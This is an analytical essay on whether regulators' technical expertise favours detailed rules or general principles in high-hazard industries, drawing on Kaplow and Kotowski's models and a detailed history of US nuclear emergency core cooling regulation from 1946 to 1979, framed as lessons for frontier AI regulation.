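# Where technical expertise sits in high-hazard industries, and what it means for choosing between detailed rules and general principles

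## Detailed rules, general principles and who has the knowledge

In nuclear power, offshore oil and gas, civil aviation and chemical manufacturing, a single failure can kill hundreds of people. Governments therefore appoint a specialised agency, the regulator, to write legally binding safety requirements, check that companies meet them and penalise those that do not. Regulators differ in how they write requirements and in how much they know about the technology, and the two differences may be connected. Governments are now deciding how to regulate frontier AI, which private companies developed. The term means general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence.

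A government that wants safe motorways can forbid anyone to drive faster than 70 miles per hour, or it can require people to drive at a reasonable speed and leave each driver to work out what that means in fog or heavy traffic. The speed limit is a detailed rule, which many regulators call prescriptive. It states the specific action, design or method that people must use. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a general principle, or goal-setting rule, which states an aim and leaves people to decide how to meet it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses this pair to introduce the same choice in AI, where the aim of preventing harm from a new model could become a requirement to test it for dangerous capabilities before release, or a requirement that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure".

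The two wordings require different people to have the knowledge. To write 70 into the law, somebody in government had to know how stopping distances and deaths vary with speed. Under the general principle, the driver has to judge this on the road, and a police officer or a court reviews that judgement afterwards. Schuett and colleagues stress that the choice is a matter of degree. A requirement to test a model for dangerous capabilities is more specific than "safe and secure", and a requirement to follow a particular published test protocol is more specific still.

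### Four types of rule

Regulators and scholars use dozens of overlapping labels for rules, and they use "performance-based" to mean different things. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, sorts rules by whether they require a means (an action) or an end (a result), and whether they address one narrow cause of harm or the whole problem. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 report on high-hazard industries, adopts this scheme and gives examples like these.

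| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **One narrow cause** | Detailed rule: install a particular type of valve | Performance-based rule: show that everyone can leave a building within a set time |
| **The whole problem** | Management-based rule: analyse your own hazards, write a safety programme and carry it out | General duty: keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

A detailed rule suits a hazard that engineers understand and can remedy in the same way everywhere. The National Academies chapter *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design* gives the example of corrosion in steel pipelines. American and Canadian regulators require operators to install cathodic protection, which applies a low-voltage current to the pipe. An inspector can check for it quickly. The main weakness of a detailed rule is that a company with a better method must still use the old one until the regulator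 grants a waiver or amends the rule, and amending it can take years.

A performance-based rule requires a specified, measurable result and allows any method of reaching it. Britain's offshore regulator, for instance, requires lifeboat places for 150 percent of the workers on a platform. The weakness of such rules is that they depend on measuring the result. New Zealand's performance standards for buildings were so vague that officials could not enforce them. A performance-based rule can also leave little choice in practice. When the US Environmental Protection Agency cut the limit on one exhaust pollutant by nearly 90 percent in 2007, only one available technology could meet it, so most engine manufacturers had to fit catalytic converters.

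A management-based rule requires a company to analyse its own hazards, write its own safety plan and follow it. Many such rules call for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This approach can address risks that vary from site to site or arise when several small faults combine. But it depends heavily on the regulator's ability to tell a serious plan from one written only to satisfy the rule, and the National Academies list missing expertise among its chief drawbacks. Small companies also struggle to comply. When hundreds of American gas utilities came under a management-based rule, many complained that they lacked the engineers for it and would have preferred plain instructions. There is some evidence from chemical plants on whether self-written plans reduce accidents.

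A general duty covers the whole problem by specifying the result to be achieved. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act, for example, obliges employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. In Coglianese's scheme, this type of rule works mainly through penalties and liability after something has gone wrong. This is a weakness because managers may believe the accident will never happen, or know that bankruptcy would cap what they pay, and a penalty after a catastrophe comes too late to help anyone. However, a regulator can also apply a general principle before any accident by requiring a company to show how its conduct meets the aim, which is why general principles and safety cases often go together.

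Schuett and colleagues note that some scholars treat performance-based, goal-based and management-based regulation as largely the same, since all are less specific than detailed rules. When considering expertise, it is better to keep them apart, because a regulator must be able to measure a result to enforce a performance-based rule, whereas enforcing a management-based one requires the ability to judge an argument. In practice, regulators combine the types. The US pipeline regulator requires every operator to join a call-before-you-dig system, which is a detailed rule, and also to write its own programme for preventing excavation damage. The National Academies found that such combinations are usual wherever regulators require management systems.

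### Expertise, information and capacity

A regulator needs expertise, information and capacity, and the word "knowledge" is too loose to distinguish them. Expertise is the skill to judge whether a design or practice is safe. Information is the facts about a particular plant, product or model. Capacity is the staff, money and time a regulator has to use its expertise.

A regulator can have strong general expertise and still lack detailed knowledge of the companies it regulates. In the 1990s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to establish whether tobacco companies were adding nicotine to cigarettes. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) recounts that the agency's chemists, working in its own laboratories, tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times and found nothing useful. The agency learned far more from current and former industry employees,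 and from patent applications in which the companies had advertised their control over nicotine levels. Coglianese and colleagues conclude that an agency can hire or train people with general expertise, such as in the health effects of air pollution, but that companies will nearly always have more current and detailed information about their own products and processes.

The lack of information is even clearer in frontier AI. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot independently find out which systems a developer uses internally, what those systems can do or how employees use them. Expertise in machine learning would not give regulators this information.

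A regulator's capacity depends on how many inspectors it has, how many facilities they cover and how long each inspection takes. When the National Academies studied the US offshore regulator, it had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities. They made over 20,000 inspections a year, often visiting several facilities in a day with a checklist. The British and Norwegian regulators had relatively large staffs and together oversaw fewer than 500 facilities. British inspectors would spend days on a platform talking to workers and managers. Canada's pipeline regulator reported that auditing one operator's management systems could take nearly a year.

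A government acquires expertise most reliably by building the technology itself, because its engineers then learn from their own failures. The sociologists Collins and Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it competently with those who do it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies the distinction to AI governance, which it describes as relying on interactional expertise.

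Public laboratories are a cheaper way of keeping some technical skill in government. In France, the national institute Ineris studies explosions, fires and the strength of structures. Le Coze and Journé (2024), in *The Regulator–Regulatee Relationship in High-Hazard Industry Sectors*, describe how its work helps train inspectors and draft regulations for hazardous plants. The FDA's experience with cigarettes shows that a laboratory can provide skill and facts about whatever it can obtain and test, but not what a company knows about its own production.

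Hiring from industry brings in people who have the skill and know where to look, but it costs money. The US pipeline regulator has had trouble recruiting and keeping people who can audit a management system, partly because private companies pay more. Heavy recruitment from one industry can also encourage regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public.

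An advisory panel gives regulators access to experts they don't employ. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, required a 50 percent cut in the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and set up a panel to assess ways of achieving it. Companies pooled their expertise on the panel, and the methods they found cut the use of ozone-depleting chemicals by more than 95 percent. Coglianese and colleagues attribute the cooperation to the treaty's binding target, which gave the whole industry a reason to look for substitutes. When a panel meets before any obligation exists, its members have less to gain from taking part and more reason to withhold what they know.

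Delegation goes further than advice, because the regulator lets company employees make findings on its behalf. This saves the regulator a great deal of work and leaves the judgement to people who know the product, but it works only if the regulator keeps enough expertise to notice a bad finding. Resident inspectors are close to the reverse, since they are the regulator's own staff working permanently at one plant. They gather information that a visiting inspector would not come across, but each inspector covers only one site.

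Finally, a regulator can require companies to supply the information it needs. The FDA will not approve a drug, and the Federal Aviation Administration will not approve a new aircraft design, until the manufacturer has submitted extensive test results. Safety cases rest on the same idea. This approach moves much of the work to the company, but the regulator still needs skill. Coglianese and colleagues point out that an agency that compels disclosure must know what to ask for, and that companies rarely volunteer more than exactly what was requested. French inspectors who doubt a safety case can demand a review by an outside expert, but the operating company chooses the expert and signs the contract.

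Nearly all of these methods leave the regulator relying to some degree on the companies it oversees. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) identifies this as a general difficulty in the independent supervision of frontier AI, since a supervisor may need information, access and expertise from the laboratories it checks.

### What a rule costs and what a principle costs

The best-known economic argument about this choice is in *Rules Versus Standards*, by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992). Kaplow compares rules, whose content is set before anyone acts, with general principles, which lawyers call standards and whose content is set only afterwards, when somebody judges a particular act. Rules usually cost more to create, because a government has to work out the right conduct in advance. Principles usually cost more to apply, because each company must work out what the principle requires of it, and an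 official or a judge must then work it out again. The choice therefore depends largely on how often the question will come up. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a requirement if they can find out cheaply what it means, which favours rules.

An example with invented numbers shows how the regulator's expertise affects the comparison between a rule and a principle. Suppose a rule takes 20 expert-years to write and 0.1 of an expert-year to apply in each case, where a case is any decision about whether a design or practice complies. A principle takes 2 expert-years to write and 1 to apply in each case. For N cases, the rule takes 20 + 0.1N expert-years and the principle takes 2 + N. The totals are equal at 20 cases, and beyond that the rule takes less expert time.

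A regulator with little expertise would have to commission studies, train staff and correct its own early mistakes, so it would need 80 expert-years to write the same rule. The totals would then be equal when 78 = 0.9N, which raises the break-even point to about 87 cases.

| Number of cases | Principle | Rule, expert regulator | Rule, regulator with little expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 21 | 81 |
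| 20 | 22 | 22 | 82 |
| 87 | 89 | 28.7 | 88.7 |
| 200 | 202 | 40 | 100 |

*Illustrative total costs in expert-years.*

Detailed rules are harder to justify when technology changes quickly. If the regulator has to rewrite a rule from scratch each time, it bears the writing cost again, while a principle can stay as it is. In the long run, an expert regulator then needs more than 22 cases between rewrites for the rule to be worth writing, and an inexpert one needs about 89. An industry that builds a handful of large installations, each different from the last, may never produce that many.

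It is doubtful that lack of expertise makes a rule harder to write but a principle no harder to apply, as the example assumes. An official who cannot say in advance what a safe design looks like may also be slow to recognise one. Suppose inexperience raises the time needed to apply the principle from 1 expert-year per case to 4, the same fourfold increase as for writing the rule. The break-even point is then 78 divided by 3.9, or 20 cases, the same as for the expert regulator. Lack of expertise favours principles only if it hampers writing rules more than it hampers judging companies' conduct. Schuett and colleagues, who propose beginning AI regulation with principles, list among their assumptions that regulators are better placed to assess company practices than to set detailed rules.

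### When only the companies know their costs

Kaplow assumed that a regulator could pay to get the facts it needs. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) examines a harder situation, in which each company knows what a precaution would cost it but the regulator does not. The paper's running example is the capital that banks must hold, but its model covers any requirement to take a minimum level of care.

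Each company either takes or does not take a precaution that is worth b to the public. The precaution costs some companies L, which is less than b, and others H, which is more than b. Ideally only the low-cost companies would take it, but the regulator must set one requirement for everybody. Under a rule, the regulator moves first. It estimates the share of companies with low costs and should demand the precaution if that share is at least (H − b) ÷ (H − L).

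Under a principle, each company decides whether to take the precaution while guessing what the regulator will eventually require. The regulator sets the requirement after seeing what the companies have done. A company that did too little must then pay for the precaution plus an adjustment cost, k, for the late change. A company that did more than necessary may also pay k to drop the precaution. Each company bases its guess about other companies' costs partly on its own. A low-cost company thinks many others probably have low costs too, so it expects a strict requirement and acts early. A high-cost company expects a lenient requirement and waits. The regulator can therefore infer the share of companies with low costs from the share that act early.

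Kotowski and colleagues work through a case with L = 0.1, H = 1, b = 0.5 and k = 0.05, in which the share of low-cost companies is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Under a rule, the critical share is 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 56 percent. The regulator's best estimate is 50 percent, so it demands nothing and the public gains nothing. Under a principle, the regulator demands the precaution whenever more than 55 percent of companies have already taken it. The average gain is 0.076 after subtracting the cost of the late changes. If the share is likely to be near the middle, the regulator is less uncertain to begin with and the gain drops to 0.046.

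They find that principles do better when adjustment is cheap and the regulator is very unsure about companies' costs. Principles lose this advantage when adjustment is expensive. In the many-company version, once k exceeds L, no low-cost company will risk acting early while high-cost companies wait. All the companies then do the same thing, so the regulator learns nothing and a rule works at least as well. Retrofitting a finished reactor or a fleet of airliners is extremely expensive.

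The number of companies also matters. A single large company knows that the regulator is watching only it. If holding back would earn it a lenient requirement, it will hold back whatever its true costs, so the regulator can't infer those costs from its behaviour. When adjustment costs are high, it can even skip the precaution, confident that the regulator will not think a costly retrofit worth ordering. A rule set in advance removes that opportunity. But at intermediate adjustment costs, Kotowski and colleagues find that a lenient principle can work better than a rule for a large company, because a high-cost company then drops the precaution while a low-cost one finds it cheaper to leave it in place.

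How far the model applies to high-hazard industries depends on its assumption that the regulator knows b, the safety benefit of the precaution. Kotowski and colleagues concede that this may be a formidable requirement, and in a new and dangerous technology the benefit is often disputed. Their regulator has full expertise and lacks only information. The model therefore gives some support to principles where a skilled regulator lacks facts, but none where the regulator lacks the skill to judge the hazard. Kotowski and colleagues also assume that enforcement is certain and nearly costless. They think a hybrid, with a rule as a floor and a principle above it, is often better than either alone.

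### The hypothesis

A regulator's expertise depends in part on how its industry began. If a government developed the technology, it already has laboratories and employs engineers who understand the technology, so detailed rules should be fairly easy to write. When private companies developed it, the regulator has to catch up and may do better to state an aim or ask companies for plans. The hypothesis is therefore that regulators write detailed rules for industries begun by government, and rely on general principles or company-written plans for industries begun privately.

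The argument assumes that government origins give the regulator expertise and that expertise leads to detailed rules, and either assumption could be wrong. Expertise developed in government may stay in a state-owned company or a weapons laboratory and never reach the regulator, while the regulator of a private industry may recruit well and catch up within a decade. The second assumption looks even weaker. British nuclear power began in government but did not end up with detailed rules. The offshore staffing figures also count against it. The American checklist system ran with relatively few technical experts, while the British and Norwegian systems, which were built on companies' own plans, needed large and skilled workforces. Perhaps expertise allows a regulator to do without detailed rules.

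Other causes could produce the same pattern. Le Coze and Journé describe regulators abandoning prescriptive rules because the rules could not keep up with varied and changing technology, and because a state that specifies exactly what to do exposes itself to liability when the specification fails. Neither reason has much to do with who invented the technology. The order of events in each industry can partly test the hypothesis. If a regulator wrote detailed rules before it had acquired much expertise, or moved away from them as its expertise grew, that would be evidence against the hypothesis for that industry, whatever the industry's origins.

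## American nuclear power, 1946–1979: a government technology gets detailed rules

The order of events in American nuclear power complicates the link between government expertise and detailed rules, even though this should be the easiest case for the hypothesis. The government built the first reactors during the wartime atomic bomb project and kept the technology to itself for years afterwards. Its regulator began with a general principle, when almost everyone who understood reactors worked on the government's programme. The regulator wrote its detailed rules later, when companies were selling reactors faster than it could review them. By the end of 1973 it was telling companies which equations to use when predicting an accident.

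The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), headed by five commissioners. The Act required the AEC to own all the fuel for nuclear bombs and the plants that made bomb components, and it did not allow private commercial use of nuclear energy. In 1954 a new Atomic Energy Act opened the technical data to companies and let them own reactors under licence. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the change less to any shortage of electricity than to fear that the Soviet Union or Britain would take the lead in civilian nuclear power. The AEC now had to keep making weapons, encourage a commercial nuclear industry and protect the public from that industry's hazards.

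Companies were slow to respond. Nuclear plants would cost far more than coal plants, and many engineering questions were still open. In 1955 the AEC offered to do research for the companies in its own laboratories, subsidise some of the companies' research and lend them fuel free for seven years. Some members of Congress thought this was too timid and wanted the AEC to build six power plants itself. Their bill failed narrowly in 1956, and from then on the AEC needed private reactors to show that its approach was working.

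### Where the expertise lay

Most of the government's nuclear experts worked for contractors, because the AEC had inherited the wartime practice of hiring companies and universities to run its sites. In 1952, about 6,700 people worked for the AEC and about 135,000 for its contractors, a ratio of about 20 contractor employees to each official (Walker 1992, *Containing the Atom*). Union Carbide ran the national laboratory at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and groups of universities ran those at Argonne in Illinois and Brookhaven in New York. General Electric operated the Hanford works in Washington state, which made plutonium for bombs. It later became, with Westinghouse, one of the two leading vendors, the industry's term for companies that design and sell reactors. So at least one of the companies that the AEC came to regulate had worked inside the government programme since its early years.

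The AEC set up a separate regulatory staff soon after the 1954 Act. This staff wrote regulations and reviewed licence applications, but did not run the laboratories or control their research budgets. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time consultants who were recognised authorities on reactor technology, also reviewed each application independently and made a recommendation to the commissioners, who made the final decision.

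The AEC as a whole had what Collins and Evans call contributory expertise, because its employees and contractors designed, built and ran reactors. Its regulators could draw on that expertise only as far as the rest of the agency allowed.

### Judging one reactor at a time

A company that wanted to build a reactor first submitted a safety analysis and applied for a construction permit. Once it had built the plant, it applied for a licence to load fuel and operate. The AEC granted the construction permit if the application gave "reasonable assurance" that the company could run the plant at that site "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public". The staff and the advisory committee worked out what this general principle meant for each reactor.

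Walker and Wellock give two reasons for this approach. Engineers did not yet know how radiation would affect reactor materials, how well steel would last under stress or how hot water would react with uranium and other metals. The AEC also wanted companies to try different types of reactor, and no single set of engineering standards would have suited them all. The chairman of the advisory committee told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". Another motive was to promote the industry. Willard Libby, one of the commissioners, warned in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" could kill it at birth.

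The AEC did write numerical rules for one hazard almost immediately. It proposed limits on radiation doses in 1955 and brought them into force in 1957. The limits for workers copied the recommendations of a private committee of radiation experts, and the limits for the public were a tenth as high. Doctors and scientists had studied injuries from X-rays and radium since the 1890s, and a committee of professional societies and X-ray equipment manufacturers had recommended the first American dose limit in 1934. The earliest numerical rule in American nuclear regulation thus owed more to decades of experience with a particular hazard than to the government's monopoly, and nobody had comparable experience with reactor accidents.

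### The fast-reactor permit of 1956

A general principle leaves much to the people who apply it, and the AEC's commissioners had to consider more than safety. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The design was much more complex than those of the water-cooled reactors in earlier applications. The advisory committee reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. It also doubted that the applicants could answer the open questions on schedule.

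The regulatory staff was more optimistic because the company had agreed to run tests. During the review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he intended to attend the groundbreaking, and the AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy of the committee's report. The commissioners approved the permit three to one, adding the word "conditional" to show that the company would have to settle the safety questions before operating. Harold Vance, who voted for the permit, admitted that they would not ordinarily issue one on this basis, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program".

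The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, was furious and asked its staff whether a separate agency should take over regulation. The staff advised against it for the time being, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress chose a smaller reform. A 1957 law, meant mainly to insure reactor owners against accident claims, gave the advisory committee a permanent legal basis, made its reports on applications public and required a public hearing on each application. The AEC had received clear expert advice in good time and had overridden it because it also had an industry to promote.

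### Bigger reactors and many more of them

The AEC could review reactors individually while there were few of them. In 1962 the country had 14 operating or under construction. The following year General Electric offered to build a complete 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek in New Jersey for a fixed price of $66 million, expecting to lose money but gain customers. Westinghouse made similar offers. Utilities ordered 4 reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966, 31 in 1967 and 17 in 1968.

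The designs also grew, and vendors were soon selling reactors of 800 to 1,000 megawatts, although operating experience was limited to units of about 200 megawatts or less. The vendors called this "design by extrapolation". By the time Oyster Creek began operating in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors.

Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent, so each employee had nearly five times as many cases. The average review of a construction permit lengthened from about a year to more than 18 months, and utilities complained bitterly. The staff was short of capacity more than expertise. Kaplow's argument favours rules here, because the same questions about the same few vendors' designs were coming up in dozens of applications.

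Larger reactors also raised a question about emergency cooling that individual reviews could not easily settle. The core of a water-cooled reactor consists of thousands of fuel rods, which are long, thin tubes of zirconium alloy (the cladding) filled with uranium oxide pellets. Water flowing between the rods carries away the heat. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, the chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat, and without fresh water the core would eventually melt. The emergency core cooling system is designed to pump water back in before that happens.

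Until the mid-1960s the AEC relied on the containment, the thick structure around the reactor, to hold in the radioactivity even if the core melted. The advisory committee was the first to warn that the containment might not do this in the new, larger reactors. At the committee's urging, the AEC appointed a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge, which reported in October 1967 that a melted core could breach the containment if emergency cooling failed. Public safety therefore depended on the emergency cooling system, which nobody had tested at anything like full size.

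### The semiscale tests

The AEC had been planning a test reactor in Idaho for this purpose since the early 1960s, but the project was years late, partly because of weak management and a change of design. The AEC had also moved money from safety research on existing reactors to the fast breeder, which its chairman called a national priority.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary experiments known as the semiscale tests. They heated a small simulated core with electricity, let the cooling water escape through a break in the system, and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure in the vessel held the emergency water back, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

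The apparatus was a poor copy of a power reactor. Its core was 9 inches long instead of 144, and its water channels had a different layout, so the tests could not show that emergency cooling would fail in an actual plant. The unexpected result cast more serious doubt on the computer programs that engineers used to predict such accidents. Vendors had used similar programs to design the emergency systems of commercial reactors, with very little experimental evidence to check the programs against.

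The AEC tried to settle the matter quickly and quietly. According to Walker and Wellock, it withheld the results even from the Joint Committee and gave a new task force a month to draft a paper.

### From "abundant" cooling to 2,300 degrees

By coincidence, the AEC had just adopted general design criteria for reactors. Criterion 35, published in February 1971, required every plant to have "a system to provide abundant emergency core cooling". The system had to prevent damage serious enough to interfere with further cooling, but the criterion did not define "abundant" with a number.

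On 29 June 1971 the AEC published interim criteria that included numerical limits. Calculations had to show that, in an accident, the cladding would get no hotter than 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit (1,260 degrees Celsius) and no more than 1 percent of it would react with water or steam. Two other criteria had no numerical limits. The core had to keep a shape that water could still cool, and the system had to keep removing heat for as long as the fuel produced it. The AEC described several computer models that it would accept for the calculation but allowed companies to propose others.

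Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, and others later asked the AEC to shut down or restrict 20 plants, and a federal appeals court had to decide how the two sets of criteria fitted together. In *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), printed in the Environmental Law Reporter, the court described the general design criteria as engineering goals and the interim criteria as the limits that gave one of those goals a definite meaning. A plant that met the limits therefore met the goal. On this point, American nuclear regulation had moved from a principle to numerical limits in little more than four months.

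The AEC set its criteria for emergency core cooling systems before its own experts had agreed on the numbers. On 1 June 1971 Morris Rosen, who headed the AEC branch responsible for analysing these systems, and his deputy Robert Colmar told the task force that its whole approach was mistaken. They wrote that it treated the computer programs as reliable, when the results showed that nobody could predict the systems' performance with enough assurance to license reactors. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, an account from the period that is sympathetic to the AEC's critics, adds that every reactor then operating or awaiting a licence could satisfy the criteria. Walker and Wellock partly disagree, saying that some plants would have to run at lower temperatures and so produce less power.

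The advisory committee took a middle position. In its *Report on Interim Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1972), it told the AEC's chairman that the criteria were, on balance, adequate for interim use, though some provisions were clearly cautious and others perhaps not. It asked for more experiments and for better cooling systems in future plants.

### The hearings

Opponents of new plants soon began raising emergency cooling in the licensing hearings for individual reactors. To avoid arguing the same point at each plant, the AEC decided to hold one national hearing and write a rule for all of them. The hearing opened in January 1972, took up 135 days over a year and a half, and produced a transcript of more than 22,000 pages. Four vendors (Babcock & Wilcox, Combustion Engineering, General Electric and Westinghouse) took part, along with 17 utilities, three states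 and a coalition of about 60 environmental groups and individuals.

The coalition relied on the Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Daniel Ford, an economist in his twenties, did much of the questioning, and the physicist Henry Kendall did the technical analysis. Neither had worked on reactors, but they had visited Oak Ridge in November 1971 and found to their surprise that the laboratory's safety researchers shared many of their doubts.

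Researchers from the AEC's own laboratories then expressed doubts about the emergency cooling criteria under questioning. Philip Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge metallurgist, had overseen experiments in which fuel rods swelled, buckled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the 2,300-degree limit. Swollen rods could block the channels through which emergency water had to flow. The AEC had cancelled funding for this work in June 1971, the same month it published the criteria. When a lawyer for the coalition asked Rittenhouse who else had reservations, he read out 28 names from the AEC's laboratories and headquarters. One was William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge. Cottrell had written to the AEC that he and his colleagues were not certain the criteria would provide the assurance the agency claimed.

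The AEC's regulatory staff was divided too. Stephen Hanauer, who chaired the task force, defended the criteria as cautious enough. Norman Lauben, a member of the task force, testified that a change of as little as 20 percent in one variable might turn an acceptable result into a melted core. When asked which of them understood that part of the problem better, Hanauer said Lauben did.

Part of the explanation was how the AEC had organised its research. Milton Shaw, who led the development of new reactors, also controlled the budget for safety research and reviewed the laboratories' reports before publication. The manager of nuclear safety research at the Idaho site testified that this review inhibited free discussion of safety. His laboratory had removed from its reports nearly everything about what the semiscale tests might mean for real reactors. Shaw accepted the word "censoring" but said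 he was keeping speculation out of factual reports. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, wrote to the AEC's chairman that the national laboratories should have been closely involved in preparing the interim criteria but had not been.

Few of the dissenting experts wanted to shut plants down. They objected that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was claiming to know more than the experiments had shown. The AEC's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) acknowledges disagreements among its consultants but maintains that the great majority of knowledgeable experts thought its revised proposals cautious. The appeals court similarly found that most witnesses considered the interim criteria safe to use while the AEC worked on a permanent rule. Outside the hearing, Leeper (1973), in *How safe are reactor emergency cooling systems?*, argued that computer simulations,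 checked against a variety of experiments, provided assurance that the systems would work.

The hearings matter for the hypothesis because they show that a regulator can fail to use expertise its own government has. Some of the country's most knowledgeable people on emergency cooling worked in laboratories that the AEC owned, yet it took an economist and a physicist from outside to bring their views into the rule-making. Kendall told the hearing that the trouble with the Oak Ridge experts was "that they are not heard", not that they were ignorant.

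### What the final rule required

The staff revised its proposals based on the evidence, and the commissioners essentially adopted them on 28 December 1973. One part of the rule sets limits on the calculated accident, and the other prescribes how to calculate it.

The first limit is that the cladding must not exceed 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 degrees Celsius), 100 degrees lower than before. Hot zirconium reacts with steam and gives off more heat, so any temperature limit helps to prevent a runaway reaction. The staff thought 2,300 degrees was low enough for that. It chose the lower figure because zirconium also absorbs oxygen and becomes brittle, and brittle cladding may shatter when cold emergency water hits it. Oak Ridge researchers had held six samples at 2,400 degrees for two minutes and then slowly crushed them. All six broke without bending, even though more than 65 percent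 of the wall was still metal that is normally ductile. Great heat could evidently make the cladding brittle before much of it had visibly turned to oxide.

The vendors disputed this. Babcock & Wilcox argued that the samples had been hotter than the laboratory reported. The staff accepted that the objection had some merit but kept to 2,200 degrees and said it would reconsider when better data arrived. Both sides understood the metallurgy, and the regulator could defend its position because a government laboratory had done the experiments.

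The second limit is that oxidation must not consume more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point, or about 0.1 millimetres of a wall 0.6 millimetres thick. It supplements the temperature limit, because cladding that stays below 2,200 degrees can still become brittle if it remains hot for long enough. The staff derived the oxidation limit from tests in which researchers heated cladding in steam and then quenched it with water.

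The third limit is on hydrogen, an explosive gas released when zirconium reacts with steam. The total must not exceed 1 percent of the amount that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. Unlike the oxidation limit, which applies to the worst spot, this limit applies to the whole core. Roughly, if 6 percent of the cladding reached the 17 percent oxidation limit and the rest did not react, the core would produce slightly more hydrogen than the rule allows (0.06 × 0.17 = 1.02 percent).

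The rule kept the two requirements that the interim criteria had expressed in words, a coolable core and long-term removal of heat.

All these limits apply to calculated results, because nobody can break the main pipe of a working power reactor to see what happens. A company could meet almost any limit by choosing optimistic assumptions, so the AEC also specified the assumptions, in Appendix K to the rule.

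| Required assumption | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The reactor has been running at 102 percent of its licensed power | Allows for instruments that read too low |
| Decay heat is 1.2 times the value in a published standard | Allows for uncertainty about the heat left in the fuel |
| The cladding reacts with steam at the rate given by the Baker–Just equation, and steam never runs short | Prevents companies from assuming a slower reaction |
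| For certain large pipes, the break is instant and complete, and water escapes from both ends | Represents a very fast loss of water |
| One component of the safety equipment fails | Tests whether the backup equipment is sufficient |

Several of these assumptions compound. Under the first two, the calculation starts with about 22 percent more decay heat than the standard would give at full licensed power (1.02 × 1.2 = 1.224). Companies also had to allow for the swelling and bursting of fuel rods, the effect that Rittenhouse and the Union of Concerned Scientists had emphasised. For some breaks, they had to count the emergency water injected in the first phase of the accident as lost, a direct response to the semiscale tests.

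In terms of the four types of rule, the limits are performance-based. The staff insisted that the limits did not approve or forbid any particular cooling system, and a vendor could meet them with whatever pumps and pipes it liked, or by running the reactor at lower power. Appendix K is a detailed rule, but it prescribes a method of analysis, not equipment. The two belong together because, where nobody can measure the result, the regulator has to control how it is predicted.

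Government laboratories and reactor vendors both supplied knowledge behind the rule. Researchers at Argonne developed the Baker–Just equation, and much of the evidence on brittle cladding came from Oak Ridge. But most of the computer programs belonged to the vendors. The Atomic Energy Commission staff's draft of April 1973 named Westinghouse's programs and listed the changes that would make them acceptable, while the programs from the AEC's own safety research were still under development. Some of the test data also came through the vendors. Leyse (2018), in *NRC Cherry-Picking in the Post-Fukushima Era*, points out that the AEC had paid Westinghouse and General Electric to test how well their own emergency cooling systems worked.

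None of the main parties liked the outcome. All the vendors except General Electric had wanted the AEC to relax the interim criteria, and General Electric had opposed any tightening. Kendall called the changes largely "cosmetic", because the basic experiments were still missing. The AEC's own conduct gave the critics some support, because in the autumn of 1972, with the hearing only half finished, it had told its licensing boards to disregard emergency cooling and go ahead with 17 new plants.

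This history only partly supports the hypothesis. Without evidence from government laboratories, the AEC would have struggled to defend a figure such as 2,200 degrees against four vendors. But those laboratories had existed since the 1940s, and for most of that time the AEC had regulated by judgement. It turned to detailed rules when it had too many applications to judge, a test result it couldn't explain and opponents who raised the same question at every plant. Uncertainty contributed as much to the detail as knowledge did, since several of the required assumptions covered what nobody had measured. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later found some of the methods more cautious than new data justified.

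### Dividing the AEC

The hearings strengthened an old argument that one agency should not both promote and regulate nuclear power. In 1973 the AEC's new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research on conventional reactors away from Shaw, who soon resigned. The energy crisis of 1973–74 had the decisive influence, leading President Nixon to ask Congress for an agency that could license plants faster. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and divided its work between the Energy Research and Development Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

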